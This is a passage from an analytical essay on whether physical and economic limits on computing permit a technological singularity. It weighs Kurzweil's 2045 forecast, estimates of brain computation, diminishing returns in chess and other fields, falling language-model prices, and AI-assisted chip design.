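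In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense. But he argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would change the world enough to reasonably approximate one. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of a fixed quality. The device limits in the table would end an inward explosion, and the planetary limit would end an outward one. Hutter also concedes that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier, and that the result might then be only another speed-up in economic growth.

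If a singularity required one machine as powerful as a brain for every living person, it would need about 8 × 10^25 operations per second, assuming 10^16 per brain. Conventional chips at their limit could supply that with 17 gigawatts, about a third of the power data centres already use.

Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is far higher. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, he multiplies the computing power that $1,000 will buy by the world's yearly spending on computing. His target of a billion times the capacity of the human race comes to 10^35 calculations per second. To run at that rate, conventional chips at their limit would need 120 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Chips at the Landauer limit would need less than 1% of that sunlight, but on the present trend, chips will take sixty years to reach that limit.

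Electricity prices are also a problem for Kurzweil's threshold, which requires $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of the human race. If chips were free and the whole $1,000 went on five years of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, it would buy a continuous 228 watts. That is enough for about 10^18 operations per second at the conventional limit and 1.6 × 10^22 at the Landauer limit. Both figures are well above the capacity of one brain, but the capacity of the human race, 10^26, is about 6,000 times more than even the Landauer limit allows. Kurzweil's forecast therefore needs reversible computers or extraordinarily cheap electricity.

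The argument that limits are too distant to matter holds for very large numbers of machines as capable as people, but not for the amount of computing Kurzweil uses to set the date of the singularity.

### How much computing is one brain?

All these comparisons assume a figure for the brain's computing power, and published figures differ by up to a factor of 100,000. Moravec's, scaled up from the retina, was about 10^14 operations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu use a 2020 study by Joseph Carlsmith, whose best guess was 10^15, and treat 10^16 as the high end. Hutter finds that several methods give between 10^15 and 10^16, including counting neurons and their connections, scaling up simulations of small pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition software with the part of the brain that handles hearing. Kurzweil's figure for simulating every connection in detail was 10^19.

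The table shows when $1,000 of hardware reaches each level. The two steady rates start from the Google computer of 2023 on Kurzweil's chart.

| Operations per second for one brain | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2017 | by 2023 | by 2023 |
| 10^15 | 2020 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10^16 | 2023 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10^19 | 2031 | 2045 | 2051 |

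Under Kurzweil's accelerating formula, the full range of brain estimates spreads the date over about 15 years. If computing doubles every 1.7 years instead, the spread is 28 years, so the brain estimate matters more when progress is slower. In 2007 Kurzweil expected $1,000 of conventional chips to be able to simulate the brain by about 2020. That date was a few years too early if a brain needs 10^14 operations per second, and more than a decade too early if it needs 10^16.

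A tenfold difference in the estimate of the brain's computation can also decide an economic argument. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, people invest part of the economy's output in AI workers, who then produce more. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, an AI worker costs about $15,000 at 2023 computing prices, and the economy grows by more than 30% a year if it saves at least a fifth of its output. At 10^16, the worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output to grow that fast. But if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the worker's cost falls by a factor of ten in less than six years.

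### Exponential computing, linear gains

The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that more computing power leads to runaway intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but not to improve themselves exponentially after that. He argues that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

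Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is better. If the first redesign raises a machine's intelligence by half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine can go on improving forever without reaching twice its original intelligence. He also points out that skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them improve the methods for training neural networks. That point was fair in 2016, but it is much weaker now that coding agents do part of the work at the companies that build them.

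Edward Felten, a computer scientist, supported the case for diminishing returns with data in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Chess programs have ratings on the Elo scale, where a player with a 100-point lead can expect to score 64%. For more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, and ratings rose in a straight line. If designing better machines is like chess, Felten argues, intelligence *I* grows according to:

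d*I*/d*t* ∝ log *I*

The solution grows roughly as *t* log *t*, barely faster than a straight line.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found the same pattern in five fields. Ten times as much computing went with:

- 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go
- three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate
- 6.7 more points out of 100 for predicting the shapes of proteins
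- a rise of 43 percentage points in BP's success rate at drilling for oil

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" finds that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. According to the paper, if the price of computing stops falling, each further step in performance will cost ten times as much as the last.

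Walsh himself gives the best reply, which is that whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, and Elo is a logarithmic scale. The 242 points gained from each tenfold increase in computing multiply the odds of winning by about four, so chess programs did improve exponentially when measured in odds. But this still isn't enough for an explosion, because odds rise only as computing to the power of 0.6. If a computer's contribution to designing its successor rose in the same way, each doubling of computing would take about a third longer than the one before.

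Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, argues that diminishing returns need not have a ceiling. For example, the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number. This is true, but the sum grows too slowly to give much support for expecting a singularity. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

A more useful reply is that small gains in skill can have large effects. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task made up of many steps, all of which must go right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it has an even chance of finishing a task of length:

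*H* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. This improvement looks trivial on a chart of accuracy, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Real work breaks both assumptions, but small gains in accuracy can still greatly increase the length of tasks a model can handle.

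Erdil and Besiroglu accept that ideas get harder to find but still think growth could explode. Like Davidson, they argue that if AI could do all human work, output could be spent on adding more AI workers. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy, they calculate that growth would then accelerate as long as doubling all the workers and machines raised output by at least 60%. That condition is easy to meet. The scenario also requires AI that can do nearly everything, which is more demanding, and even with such AI they rate explosive growth this century only about as likely as not.

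### Software

Chess also shows how much better software can contribute, which the hardware trend leaves out. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program, running on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. A few years later, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him. This makes Thompson and colleagues' own estimate for chess, which attributes 88% of the variation to computing, hard to take at face value. Programs and computers improved together, so a statistical comparison can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

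In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, halving every four to five months. By comparison, the price-performance of AI chips takes about twenty months to double.

They separated the causes by looking at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to these models, so none can charge much above cost, and a price that falls faster for models in general points to shrinking profit margins. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they credit what is left to better algorithms. The three causes multiply to give the total:

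| Yearly fall in price for the same score | Graduate-level science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| More competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The paper's hardware figure mistakenly treats a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar in its source as a 30% annual fall in price, which would raise performance per dollar by 43%. The error makes little difference, because Epoch AI's newer estimate of the annual rise is 49%, which is close to 43%.

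The choice of models matters more. The table covers only models that offered the best value when they appeared. Among all downloadable models, the price of a given score on the science questions fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the margin of error is wide enough that it may not have fallen. For a third benchmark, on fixing software, the central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, but the 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

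The cost of using the best available model has also risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues link about half of the progress on the science questions to higher spending. This is roughly what Walsh and Felten would expect at the frontier, even as the abilities of earlier models become very cheap.

Kurzweil's chart counts calculations per dollar, so it leaves out improvements in algorithms. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year while hardware improves by 49%, a dollar will buy about 4.5 times as much useful computing each year. If the estimate of the computing needed to match a brain were a hundred times too low, hardware gains alone would take about eleven years to make up the difference, while hardware and algorithms together would take about three.

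Better software also gets around the energy limits by reducing the number of operations a task needs. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about twelve factors of ten. It estimates that a person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10^24 operations, 100,000 times fewer than it expected a future model's training to take. It estimates that better data and algorithms than the brain's could add another four to ten factors of ten. Human brains are a working example of the first gain, but the second is speculation, and Forethought calls the whole estimate rough.

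### When AI designs the chips

Software could speed up hardware progress as well. Hutter repeats an argument from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work to double it. Once AI systems do the research, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next takes half as long. This hyperbolic growth would reach infinity after four years. Moore's law would then fail because progress accelerated enormously, rather than because it slowed down as people usually expect.

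Chip designers have relied on software for decades, and better tools improve the chips. Markov describes an optimisation method that cut the power use of some Intel chips by 30%. AI could improve designs much further, and by lowering the cost of design it could make specialised chips worthwhile for many more users.

Any such effect has yet to show up in the price-performance of AI chips, which is improving no faster than the rate Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008. NVIDIA's new Rubin chip has about 3.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of the 2024 B200, but a Rubin data centre does only about 1.4 times as many operations per joule as a B200 chip on its own. This comparison understates the improvement because it counts the whole site's power only for Rubin, but it shows no sign of a sudden acceleration. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as much text per megawatt for one large model, a gain that must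 come largely from memory, networking and software.

Solomonoff's argument also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, but AI can't shorten the wait for test wafers. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of thinking and six months of manufacturing and testing, and only the thinking time halves with each doubling. The doubling time then falls from 24 months to 15, then 10.5, and settles near six, so growth becomes very fast but never infinite.

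If energy efficiency improved on that schedule, chips would reach the conventional limit after about seven years and the Landauer limit after 14, instead of 23 and 60 years on the present trend. AI that is good at designing chips would therefore make the physical limits matter sooner.
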